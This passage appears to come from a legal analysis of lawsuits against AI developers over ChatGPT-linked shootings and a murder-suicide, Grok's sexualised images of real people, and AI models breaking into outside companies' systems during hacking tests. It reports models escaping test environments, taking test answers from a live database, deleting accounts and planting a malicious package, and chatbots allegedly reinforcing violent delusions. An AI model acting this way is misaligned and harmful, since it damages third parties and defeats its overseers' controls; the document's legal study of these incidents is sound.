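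The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs make a similar claim about GPT-4o, the model Van Rootselaar used. One complaint alleges that OpenAI built it to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts" instead of challenging them. To use strict liability, the plaintiffs must also persuade the court that a chatbot is a product, but an ordinary negligence claim does not require this. Their lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, contrasts ChatGPT with a search engine: "This is technology where the chatbot is helping plan murders" (quoted in Claims Journal).

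OpenAI says the plaintiffs have quoted the conversations selectively. By the company's count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs say an update in the autumn of 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI answers that she disliked the new version, wrote that she would use other AI tools, and afterwards used ChatGPT over 90% less.

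The fall in use is useful evidence for OpenAI, because if she did most of her later planning elsewhere or alone, ChatGPT's part in the attack was smaller. The number of refusals matters less than how often ChatGPT helped her and with what. Someone who asks 1,900 dangerous questions and is refused 1,800 times still gets 100 answers. The refusals may even help the plaintiffs. If ChatGPT repeatedly detected that her requests were dangerous, they can argue that the company had plenty of warning, although a court might not accept that the company knew what its software detected.

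Aiding and abetting is harder to prove than negligence because it generally requires knowingly giving substantial help with the wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub by failing to remove the group's accounts. The companies had treated the attackers like any other users. Chatbot cases differ because the software composes advice for one person, but the plaintiffs would still have to show that OpenAI itself knew what it was helping with, not just that its model had received the information.

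### Whether a call to the police would have stopped her

If the court accepts that OpenAI had to report Van Rootselaar, the families must still show that a report would probably have prevented the shooting. The police would have had eight months to visit her, look for weapons or arrange treatment, but they might also have investigated, found nothing they could act on and closed the file.

Courts in both countries normally ask whether the harm would more likely than not have been avoided. Victims can recover all of their losses if the evidence suggests that a report had a 60% chance of preventing the attack, but nothing if it suggests 40%. A developer whose reports would each have a 40% chance of preventing a killing would therefore pay nothing for failing to make them, even though the reports would save many lives overall. Its *s* in the earlier formula would be zero.

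OpenAI could also argue that Van Rootselaar's crime was a superseding cause, meaning a new cause that broke the link between OpenAI's conduct and the deaths. A deliberate crime often is one. The argument is weak, however, when the defendant had a duty to guard against that very crime. A therapist who should have warned Tarasoff could not escape liability by pointing out that Poddar chose to kill her. In a duty-to-warn case, the dispute about superseding cause is therefore mostly about whether the duty exists.

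### Surveillance and false alarms

A duty to report dangerous users would give developers a reason to read more private conversations and to report more people who would never have hurt anyone. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that overly strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to the people who need them. He also said it is often unclear what causes someone to commit an atrocity.

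False alarms are hard to avoid because so few users are planning a killing. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 50 are planning one. If its software and reviewers caught 90% of those 50 and wrongly reported only one in 100,000 of everyone else, the police would receive the names of 45 dangerous people and about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one report in a hundred would be right. Even with a tenth as many false reports, about eleven out of twelve reports would be wrong. Some of the people reported would be novelists, and others would be in a mental health crisis in which a visit from armed police could be dangerous.

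The judges in *Tarasoff* had a version of the same argument. Psychiatrists told the court that they could not reliably predict violence, and the majority answered that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. Justice Clark, dissenting, thought that patients would stop confiding in therapists or avoid treatment, and that this would increase violence. Some evidence supports him. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states that adopted duties to warn at different times and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. That is a single study of a rare crime, and people may not respond to a chatbot company's reporting policy as they would to a therapist's. Still, it is a reason to doubt that more warnings always mean fewer deaths.

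This objection is weaker on the facts the Tumbler Ridge families allege. OpenAI was already scanning conversations, its systems flagged this account, and people at the company read the messages. A duty to act on a threat that trained reviewers have found credible would require no extra surveillance.

Making a developer liable only once its staff have recognised a threat might encourage it to look for threats less, because that would reduce its liability. A duty that also covered threats the developer *should* have noticed would remove that incentive, but it would bring back the pressure to monitor everyone.

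A developer that sets its own reporting policy has reasons to report too little. A false alarm upsets a customer and may become a news story about spying, while the benefit of a correct report goes mostly to people who have no dealings with the company. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants laws that make reporting mandatory. He objects that only people who profit from the technology now examine the safety systems.

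OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations show an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Requiring the risk to be imminent would limit false alarms, but it might also have excluded Van Rootselaar, whom OpenAI banned eight months before her attack.

### Moving the cases to Canada

OpenAI has also asked the San Francisco court to decline the cases so that the courts of British Columbia can hear them. The company relies on *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case it has the power to hear when another country's courts are more suitable. An American court cannot transfer a case abroad, so it dismisses the suit and the plaintiffs must file again in the other country. Before dismissing, the court often requires the defendant to agree to accept the foreign court's authority.

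The judge asks whether the foreign court can offer a real remedy, then weighs practical convenience and each place's public interest. The leading case, *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), concerned a plane crash in Scotland. The Scottish victims' families wanted to sue the American manufacturers in the United States, where the law was more favourable to them. The US Supreme Court held that less favourable law abroad should ordinarily carry little weight, and that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less deference than a local plaintiff's.

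According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), OpenAI argues that the victims, police officers, mental health workers and school officials are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel them to give evidence. OpenAI also argues that the shooting raises questions about the province's own institutions, including the police, schools, gun regulation and mental health treatment, according to filings quoted in Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). The company says the province's interest "far outweighs" California's general interest in regulating companies based there.

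Some of this is persuasive. A trial about whether the RCMP would have stopped Van Rootselaar needs evidence from the RCMP, and Canadian courts can certainly provide a fair hearing. One family had already sued in Canada.

But the plaintiffs complain most about a decision made by OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco. Evidence about who overruled whom, if anybody did, is more likely to be in California. British Columbia has also chosen to sue in California itself, which makes it harder for OpenAI to object on the province's behalf to an American judge examining provincial institutions.

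Corley was still managing the cases when she ruled on the chat logs in December 2026, which suggests that she had not granted the request.

The choice of court could greatly affect what the families receive. Suppose that a jury puts a wounded child's care and lost earnings at $10 million and her suffering at another $10 million, and finds OpenAI 20% responsible and the shooter 80%. California makes each negligent defendant liable for all of the financial losses but only for its own share of the suffering. OpenAI would owe

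$10m + 0.2 × $10m = $12m.

British Columbia would let a blameless victim collect all her damages from OpenAI, but Canadian courts cap damages for suffering at roughly half a million Canadian dollars. She would get a little over $10 million, which is close to what she would get under the other system.

Damages in California and British Columbia differ much more for the parents of a child who died. California compensates them for the loss of the child's company. If a jury valued that loss at $10 million, OpenAI's 20% share would be $2 million. British Columbia has long limited such claims to the family's financial losses, which are usually very small when a child dies. Canadian courts also award punitive damages less often than American ones, and in smaller amounts.

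Altman's apology might have a different legal effect in British Columbia than in California. British Columbia's Apology Act bars the use of an apology as evidence of fault, even if the apology admits fault. California protects expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault.

Keeping the cases in San Francisco would not guarantee that California law applies to every issue, because a judge there could apply British Columbia's law to some of them. Still, the choice of court seems to matter to both sides for more than convenience. Van Rootselaar died at 18 and probably left little money, so any compensation the families get through the courts will probably have to come from OpenAI.

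### A mother and son in Connecticut

OpenAI faces two suits over the deaths of Suzanne Adams, who was 83, and her son Stein-Erik Soelberg. After months of conversations with ChatGPT, Soelberg killed his mother in the house they shared in Old Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. His estate alleges that GPT-4o told him that he was sane, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. Both estates sued in December 2025, hers in a California state court and his in the federal court in San Francisco.

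OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case because it was so similar to the mother's. He refused, explaining that a ruling about one death would not necessarily settle the other, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. ChatGPT might have encouraged delusions in a way that led to violence against Adams without causing Soelberg's suicide, or the reverse. OpenAI might also have known about one risk and not the other.

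The estates make the same legal claims, including defective design and failure to warn, but they have to prove different things:

| | Adams's estate | Soelberg's estate |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship with OpenAI | None | He was a user |
| What the design must have caused | Violence towards another person | Suicide |
| What OpenAI must have known, or should have known | That users might harm others | That users might harm themselves |
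| Main difficulty | Her son killed her | He killed himself, and had first killed her |

Adams, the mother, probably has a more sympathetic case than her son, Soelberg. She did nothing wrong and never agreed to OpenAI's terms. OpenAI can respond to his estate's claim by blaming his own acts, and courts are generally unwilling to let people profit from their crimes. His estate does have one advantage, because a developer plainly has some responsibility towards its own users, whereas Adams's estate must show that the responsibility extended to her.

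The facts also differ from Tumbler Ridge in ways that help her estate. The alleged delusions were about her in particular, so she was an identifiable victim. If ChatGPT convinced a mentally ill man that his mother was trying to kill him, it is also harder to describe the killing as his independent choice.

There is no public sign that OpenAI's staff read the conversations before she died. The estate's case therefore depends much more on how the company designed the chatbot than on the duty to warn the police.

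Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a similar suit from November 2026, which alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" to murder him and get away with it.

### Florida State University and the First Amendment

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The man accused of the shooting had allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what the man planned and had no duty to warn.

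OpenAI has a much stronger defense on the duty to warn here than in Canada. The company says it identified an account associated with the suspect shortly after the attack and then gave information to the police, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). Unless evidence emerges that someone at the company reviewed the account before the attack, the plaintiff cannot show the kind of knowledge the therapists had in *Tarasoff*.

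Her claim about encouragement raises a different question about foreseeability. OpenAI could easily have predicted that a few of its hundreds of millions of users would ask for help with a shooting, though not that this man would attack this campus. The outcome can depend on which of these the court asks about. In *Weirum*, the radio station had never heard of the two teenagers, but it was enough that the contest would foreseeably make some listener drive dangerously. OpenAI can reply that it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with violence, whereas the station urged people to hurry. It can add that shooting strangers is very different from driving too fast.

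A developer may also defend itself under the First Amendment, whose protection of speech limits private lawsuits as well as criminal laws. Goldman sees the Tumbler Ridge suits mainly as an attempt to regulate speech, and doubts that lawsuits are the right way to do that. American courts have usually refused to hold publishers liable when a reader or viewer copied something violent. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the state cannot punish someone for advocating violence unless the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so, and few chatbot conversations would meet that test.

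Detailed instructions get less free-speech protection than advocacy. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed closely. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI will not concede this, and its policies forbid using ChatGPT for violence. A court that treats intent as essential would probably distinguish *Rice* on that ground.

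Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is anyone's speech. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway declined to say that it was, at least at that early stage. The free-speech defence loses much of its force if other courts agree with her. Even if they don't, it has little to do with the main negligence claim from Tumbler Ridge, because the families there are suing OpenAI for not making a phone call.

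In June 2026 Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, accusing the company and Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, without warning users that it could be dangerous. The state's attorney general is separately conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the university shooting. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

A state that sues over misleading marketing usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death, so it can avoid the problems of duty and causation that victims face. But such a suit is mainly about what OpenAI told its customers, and the people who died at the university were not harmed by relying on an advertisement. Any penalties would also normally go to the state.

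## Sexual images made of strangers with Grok

The families suing over shootings have injuries that any court would recognise, but they struggle to show that OpenAI is responsible. When Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, altered people's photographs, it posted many of the resulting images publicly under its own name, so they are easy to trace. But the victims mostly suffered humiliation and loss of privacy, which tort law compensates less readily than physical injury.

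xAI owned the social network X at the time. It joined Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and now goes by SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

### Millions of images in eleven days

The Independent dates the image-editing feature to December 29, 2025. An X user could tag Grok under someone else's photo and ask for an edit, and Grok would post the result in reply. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* gives "Remove her clothes" as a typical request. Demand surged on December 31, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

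*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives two estimates of the scale, one by the New York Times and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | December 29 to January 8 |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
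| Images examined | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | A random 20,000 |
| Method | Two AI models, with some results checked by hand | AI-assisted classification |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The CCDH counted more kinds of people, and it treated anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

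Neither total is a count of victims. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the CCDH did not see the original photographs or the requests and did not determine who had consented. Some images may show invented people or users who asked for pictures of themselves, and one victim may appear in many images.

X limited the feature to paying users on January 8. About a week later, it said it would stop Grok's X account from putting real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that the separate Grok app and website still made sexual content in private.

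### The lawsuits

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York on January 15, 2026. She alleges that Grok altered photographs of her, including some from her childhood, to show her naked, and that xAI failed to remove the altered images when she asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

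The Verge reports that she claims Grok is "unreasonably dangerous as designed" and a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, hopes the nuisance claim will lead to an order changing Grok everywhere, not only on X, according to Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*.

A second suit, filed eight days later in California, is a proposed class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. It began with a South Carolina woman who had posted a fully clothed photograph and found a sexualised version the next day. It now has four plaintiffs, one of them a man. According to CyberScoop, they allege that xAI's executives knew what Grok could do and left out standard safeguards. The risk was already public knowledge by then, as the news site 404 Media had published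 an article in May 2025 about Grok undressing women on X, which *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) lists in its bibliography.

Two more suits extend the claims:

- Three Tennessee teenagers sued in March 2026 over sexual images made from their real photographs. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2026), also object to xAI licensing its model to other companies' apps. They later added Stability AI, a developer whose downloadable models allegedly underlie other "nudify" apps, so the case may test the liability of a component maker.
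- Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl.com, sued in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports her allegation that Grok put her in lingerie and removed her hijab. When she complained, she says, X hid the images from her but left them visible to everyone else.

xAI blames users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making child sexual abuse images with Grok, the first case of its kind, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. When two states sued in November, X's safety team replied that people had deliberately got round the safeguards. That is a better answer for images that took effort to obtain than for those Grok posted on a plain request.

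### Whether the victims had agreed to the terms

So far the courts have mostly ruled on where these cases should be heard. xAI argues that many of the people depicted are not strangers to it, because they have X accounts and X's terms require disputes to be heard in northern Texas. xAI sued St. Clair there for suing in New York. A New York federal judge ordered her case moved to Texas, and in July 2026 refused to delay the move while she asked an appeals court to intervene, according to *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026).

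The California plaintiffs have done better. xAI pointed out that three of them had clicked "Got it" on notices of new terms and kept using X. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up pages, and that one plaintiff had joined in 2009 under terms that did not provide for later changes. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge kept the case in California. He also let the plaintiffs stay anonymous because he found their fear of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

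Other judges have disagreed about X's terms. Goldman (2026), in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, describes an October ruling in New York that a "Got it" click bound a user who had no lawyer to the terms. Goldman doubts that the click signals agreement. The same month, a California judge held that Grok's own sign-up page did not show its terms clearly enough to bind a subscriber.

The fourth plaintiff in the class action is not alleged to be an X user, so X's terms can hardly bind her. She says her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor, and she learned of it after his arrest. But Grok's terms could still affect a victim without an account, because SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) are written to cover anyone who interacts with the service, and they include a waiver of class actions. Ars Technica warned that victims might accept such terms just by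 asking Grok to delete a picture.

### Injury to dignity and privacy

Negligence and product liability mainly protect people's bodies and property. Several other torts protect privacy and reputation, and none fits these images perfectly:

- Public disclosure of private facts requires a true fact, and Grok invented the bodies.
- False light covers publicity that gives an offensive false impression of someone. If the request and Grok's reply appear together, xAI can say that nobody was fooled. New York does not recognise this tort at all.
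- Defamation has the same difficulty, since viewers must take the picture as a claim of fact.
- Appropriation covers the use of someone's likeness for gain. X's decision to reserve the feature for paying users may help here, although xAI was selling an editing tool and not pictures of any particular woman.
- Intentional infliction of emotional distress requires outrageous conduct that is deliberate or reckless. It fits the user best, but a company that kept the feature running after many complaints might also count as reckless.

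Standing to sue should be easier to establish here, since Grok published these images where anyone could see them. Someone whose altered picture stayed on a stranger's phone may have more trouble, like the consumers in TransUnion v. Ramirez whose false alerts never left the company.

The user who asked for the image is the obvious person to sue, but is often anonymous. The victim may have to sue an unnamed defendant, get a court order for X's account records, and then get a second order for the internet provider's records. She may then find that the user is a teenager, lives abroad or has no money. xAI can also argue that the user's crime was a superseding cause, though that defence is weaker when the company's own software made and published the picture.

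xAI has the money to pay damages, but suing it is expensive. Suppose a jury would award a victim $20,000, and taking her case to trial would cost $300,000 in lawyers' time. A lawyer working for a third of the award would get about $6,700, so no lawyer would take the case. If 10,000 people could sue together, their claims would be worth $200 million.

That is why the waiver of class actions matters so much. xAI can also argue that the images and their effects differ too much from person to person for one trial. Top Class Actions (2026) reports that the California plaintiffs want presumed and statutory damages, which do not require each victim to prove the size of her loss.

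### Section 230 step by step

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is the main US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. A defendant is generally protected if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

1. Does it provide or use an interactive computer service? X clearly does, and Grok very likely counts too.
2. Does the claim treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information? A complaint that X failed to delete a user's post does. A complaint about a dangerous design may not. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged fatal reckless driving.
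3. Did somebody else provide the information? The Act treats as a provider anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing it. Several people can therefore be providers of the same picture.

The dispute over Grok is mainly about the third question. The user chose the victim, supplied or pointed to her photograph, and asked Grok to remove her clothes. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the same appeals court held that a site loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, but not if it only offers neutral tools. On that view, Grok is a photo editor with a simpler interface, and the user's instruction made the picture unlawful. Courts have also protected automated processing of what users submit. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), a business could not sue Yelp over a star rating averaged from users' reviews.

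The argument against protection is that the user typed only a few words, while Grok produced the false body that did the harm. The comparison with a star rating fails because a rating summarises what users submitted, and no user submitted that body. The comparison with a photo editor also fails, because someone using ordinary editing software draws the image and decides whether to publish it, whereas Grok did both. St. Clair makes this argument in her complaint, where she calls Grok's output "xAI's own creation".

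The victims probably have the better argument on Section 230 when Grok itself posted the images, and recent decisions tend to support them. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter describe *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), in which a California federal court declined to treat advertisements made with Meta's AI tools simply as other people's content. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) finds that courts are increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least early in a case. No appeals court appears to have settled the question.

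When another user reposts a copy of a Grok image, X has a much stronger claim to Section 230 protection for hosting that copy. Even if victims defeat the Section 230 defence, they must still fit their injury into one of the torts above.

### Who gets the money

The Take It Down Act, a federal law enacted in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, and victims cannot sue under it.

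The Act would now require a platform to remove a covered image for everyone, not just hide it from the woman who reported it. But the Act covers nudity and sexual acts, so it probably excludes many of the bikini pictures in the estimates above, as well as images edited to remove someone's hijab. The removal duty applies to forums such as X, but probably not to an app that only generates images.

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue people who knowingly make or share sexually explicit fakes. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but the House of Representatives must pass it too. Its fixed damages of $150,000 would make many individual cases worth bringing. The damages would help less against xAI, which could say that none of its staff knew about a particular image. The Tennessee teenagers already have a similar option, because Masha's Law offers $150,000 to victims of certain federal crimes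 involving child abuse images.

| Measure | What it can do | Money for the person depicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Punish people who publish images; make platforms remove them | Restitution from a convicted offender, but nothing from the platform |
| DEFIANCE Act (not yet law when the Senate passed it) | Let victims sue makers and sharers | $150,000, or $250,000 in cases linked to assault, stalking or harassment |
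| California's AB 602 and AB 621 | Let victims sue makers, sharers and those who recklessly help them; let prosecutors seek penalties | Damages, if the victim sues |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | Let the regulator, Ofcom, order changes and fine a company up to 10% of worldwide revenue | None |
| EU Digital Services Act | Let the European Commission order changes and fine a company up to 6% of worldwide turnover | None from the fine |

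Ofcom and the European Commission both opened investigations of X in January 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened one into xAI the same month and demanded that it stop producing the images. California's laws could matter most to victims, since AB 621 applies to people who make the images and companies that recklessly help them. Recording Law's *Teens Sue xAI Over Grok's Sexually Explicit Deepfake Images* puts the maximum liability at $250,000 per violation. California's laws cover only nudity and sexual conduct, however.

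European data protection law gives victims another route to compensation. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and anyone harmed by its unlawful use can claim compensation from the company responsible, even if they were never a customer and the only harm was distress. Awards for distress have usually been modest. The EU's product liability rules are narrower because they cover psychological harm only if it is medically recognised.

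Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer protection laws on November 23, 2026. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Virginia wants restitution for consumers, which might not cover a woman shown in the images who never relied on the companies' claims about those safeguards.

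A penalty paid to a state can still give a developer a reason to protect strangers, since it costs the developer as much as paying the same sum to a victim. The strength of that reason depends on what the court counts as a violation. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. The maximum would be $25 million if the court counted 10,000 images separately, but $50,000 if it counted only 20 misleading statements. Oregon has asked its court to count misleading statements, omissions and unfair tactics separately, so its penalties may not rise with the number of people Grok undressed in images.

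## Break-ins by AI models during testing

In 2026 several developers disclosed that, while they were testing how well their models could hack, the models entered the computers of real organisations that had no part in the tests. These accidents, unlike the earlier cases, involved nobody else the company could blame, such as a driver who dropped his phone, a killer, or an X user who asked for an image.

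In a typical test, the developer gives the model a fictional company to attack and a hidden piece of information to retrieve. The developer switches off the safeguards that apply to ordinary users, to measure the most the model can do. Safety therefore depends on keeping the model away from real computers.

### Who was affected

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, made the first disclosure. It announced in July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and it had told law enforcement before anyone knew whose agent it was, according to Mondaq. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. They had left a test and taken the answers to it from Hugging Face's live database.

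Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched its own records. It describes four break-ins in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Meta confirmed one break-in (ABC7 San Francisco, *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing*, 2026), and Google confirmed three (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). The incidents at all three companies happened in tests that the security company Irregular had built or was running.

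| Model | Who was affected | What it exposed or changed | How the owner learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, July 2026 | Hugging Face, and four accounts on other services | Took test answers from a live database | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI said it was notifying the other services |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories, deleted a user account | From Anthropic |
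| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems that installed a malicious package it had published | Entered one security company's live database | From Anthropic |
| An internal Anthropic research model | A company unconnected with the test | Downloaded files and left a remote-control script | From Anthropic |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | An outside organisation | Changed settings and read one person's personal information | From Anthropic, which found the incident in August |
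| Meta's Muse Spark | An unnamed company | Reportedly changed its internal system | Not reported |
| Google's Gemini, May 2026 | Three unnamed companies | Reportedly took no information | Google says it contacted them |

None of these accounts mentions a lawsuit or a payment. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had no plans to sue, although he worried about AI agents whose creators are not accountable for them. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme that offers OpenAI's models to security teams, and Anthropic said in July that it was helping two of the organisations repair the damage. Companies in this position may prefer help and anonymity to a lawsuit that would reveal to their customers how weak their security was.

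### What changes when the developer runs the system

A break-in during testing involves no user, so the developer can't assign most of the fault to one, as Tesla did with McGee, or argue that a user's deliberate crime broke the link between its own conduct and the harm. Section 230 and the First Amendment have little to do with a break-in. The developer also has a nearly complete record of what its model did.

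The victims probably can't bring product liability claims, because the tests took place inside the developers' operations and involved no sale. OpenAI never intended to release one of the models that entered Hugging Face's systems. Victims therefore have to prove carelessness or intent, unless a court treats such tests as abnormally dangerous and applies strict liability.

Irregular is the outside company that could most plausibly be blamed. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by Irregular, whereas Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A business is liable for its own carelessness but ordinarily not for that of an independent contractor it hires, although there are exceptions for especially dangerous work. In California, a victim who proved that both the developer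 and Irregular were careless could collect all of its recoverable financial losses from the developer, which probably has more money.

### Carelessness in setting up the test

Negligence looks promising at first because the developer itself created the danger, so the victim does not have to establish the special relationship that the Tumbler Ridge families must.

There is also good evidence of a failure to take care. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) lists precautions that Anthropic or Irregular could have taken: checking every internet connection before the tests, monitoring the tests as they ran, and reviewing the records more thoroughly. US courts normally don't accept improvements made after an accident as proof of negligence, but a company's statements about what it failed to do beforehand are easier to use against it.

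Developers can argue that nobody foresaw that a model would leave a test and attack a third party. That argument is stronger for the January incident than for later ones. Anthropic had a record of the January break-in for months before noticing the break-in, and at least one later incident involved the same gap in the test set-up. A plaintiff could argue that reading the record would have prevented the later break-ins. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. After July 2026, no large developer can plausibly call such an accident unforeseeable.

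The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A victim of that test could more simply argue that the harm was foreseeable, but the victim's main claim would be against the institute, not the developer.

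A defendant could also blame the victim's poor security and ask the court to reduce the damages. The kind of loss most of these victims suffered is a larger obstacle to their claims.

### Financial loss without physical damage

Courts generally do not award damages in negligence for pure economic loss, such as the café's lost trade in the delivery robot example. In October 2015 a gas well near Los Angeles began to leak. Thousands of residents moved out in the months before the leak was stopped, and local businesses lost their customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court held that the businesses could not recover these losses from the gas company in negligence, however foreseeable the losses were.

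Courts give several reasons for the rule. Financial losses spread much further than physical ones, because each business that closes also costs its suppliers and their workers money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a case about a careless audit, Cardozo warned against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Businesses can also insure themselves against interruptions, or agree with their suppliers and customers on who will bear the loss.

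These reasons apply quite well to software. The package that Claude Mythos 5 published was available for about an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies checking for threats. If a popular online service had installed it and shut down, thousands of that service's customers might have lost a day's business.

The exceptions vary from state to state:

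- A special relationship. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a builder working for an airport's owner took too long to renovate a restaurant there. California's highest court let the restaurant's operator sue for lost profits because the work was meant to benefit that business. A company that a model hacks by accident has no comparable connection with the test.
- An identifiable victim. In *People Express v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), a railway accident forced an airline out of its terminal at Newark airport for about twelve hours. New Jersey's highest court allowed the claim because the railway had reason to foresee harm to that particular airline.
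- A duty to protect data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court let employees sue for financial losses after criminals stole their records from their employer's computers. The employer had required them to hand over the data, however, and an AI developer has made no such demand of a stranger.

The New Jersey exception would fit some of these victims better than others. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's, and Sabin reports a similar coincidence in the Gemini tests. Anyone who had looked up the fictional name beforehand could have found the real company. The companies that installed the malicious package were much harder to identify in advance.

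Deleting an account or altering a system might count as property damage and so fall outside the rule, but courts disagree about whether data is property for this purpose.

### Trespass to a computer

Trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's movable property, can apply to computers, but its requirements of harm and intent cause difficulty here.

*Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) concerned a former employee who sent critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel employees. California's highest court ruled 4–3 against Intel because the emails had not damaged its computers or stopped them from working properly. The time that staff spent reading and blocking the emails did not count as harm to the computers. Under that test, the companies whose systems Gemini entered may have no claim, since it reportedly took nothing. Muse Spark's victim has a stronger claim if the model's changes impaired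 the victim's system.

The defendant must also have meant to interfere with the property, but an honest mistake about whose it was is no excuse. In *Ranson v. Kitner*, a nineteenth-century Illinois case, hunters had to pay for a dog they shot after mistaking it for a wolf. The hunters aimed at the dog, whereas no Anthropic employee chose the companies that Claude attacked. Anthropic is therefore more like someone whose bullet goes astray, which falls under negligence law. The comparison with the hunters holds only if the law treats the model's choice of target as the developer's own.

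### The federal hacking law

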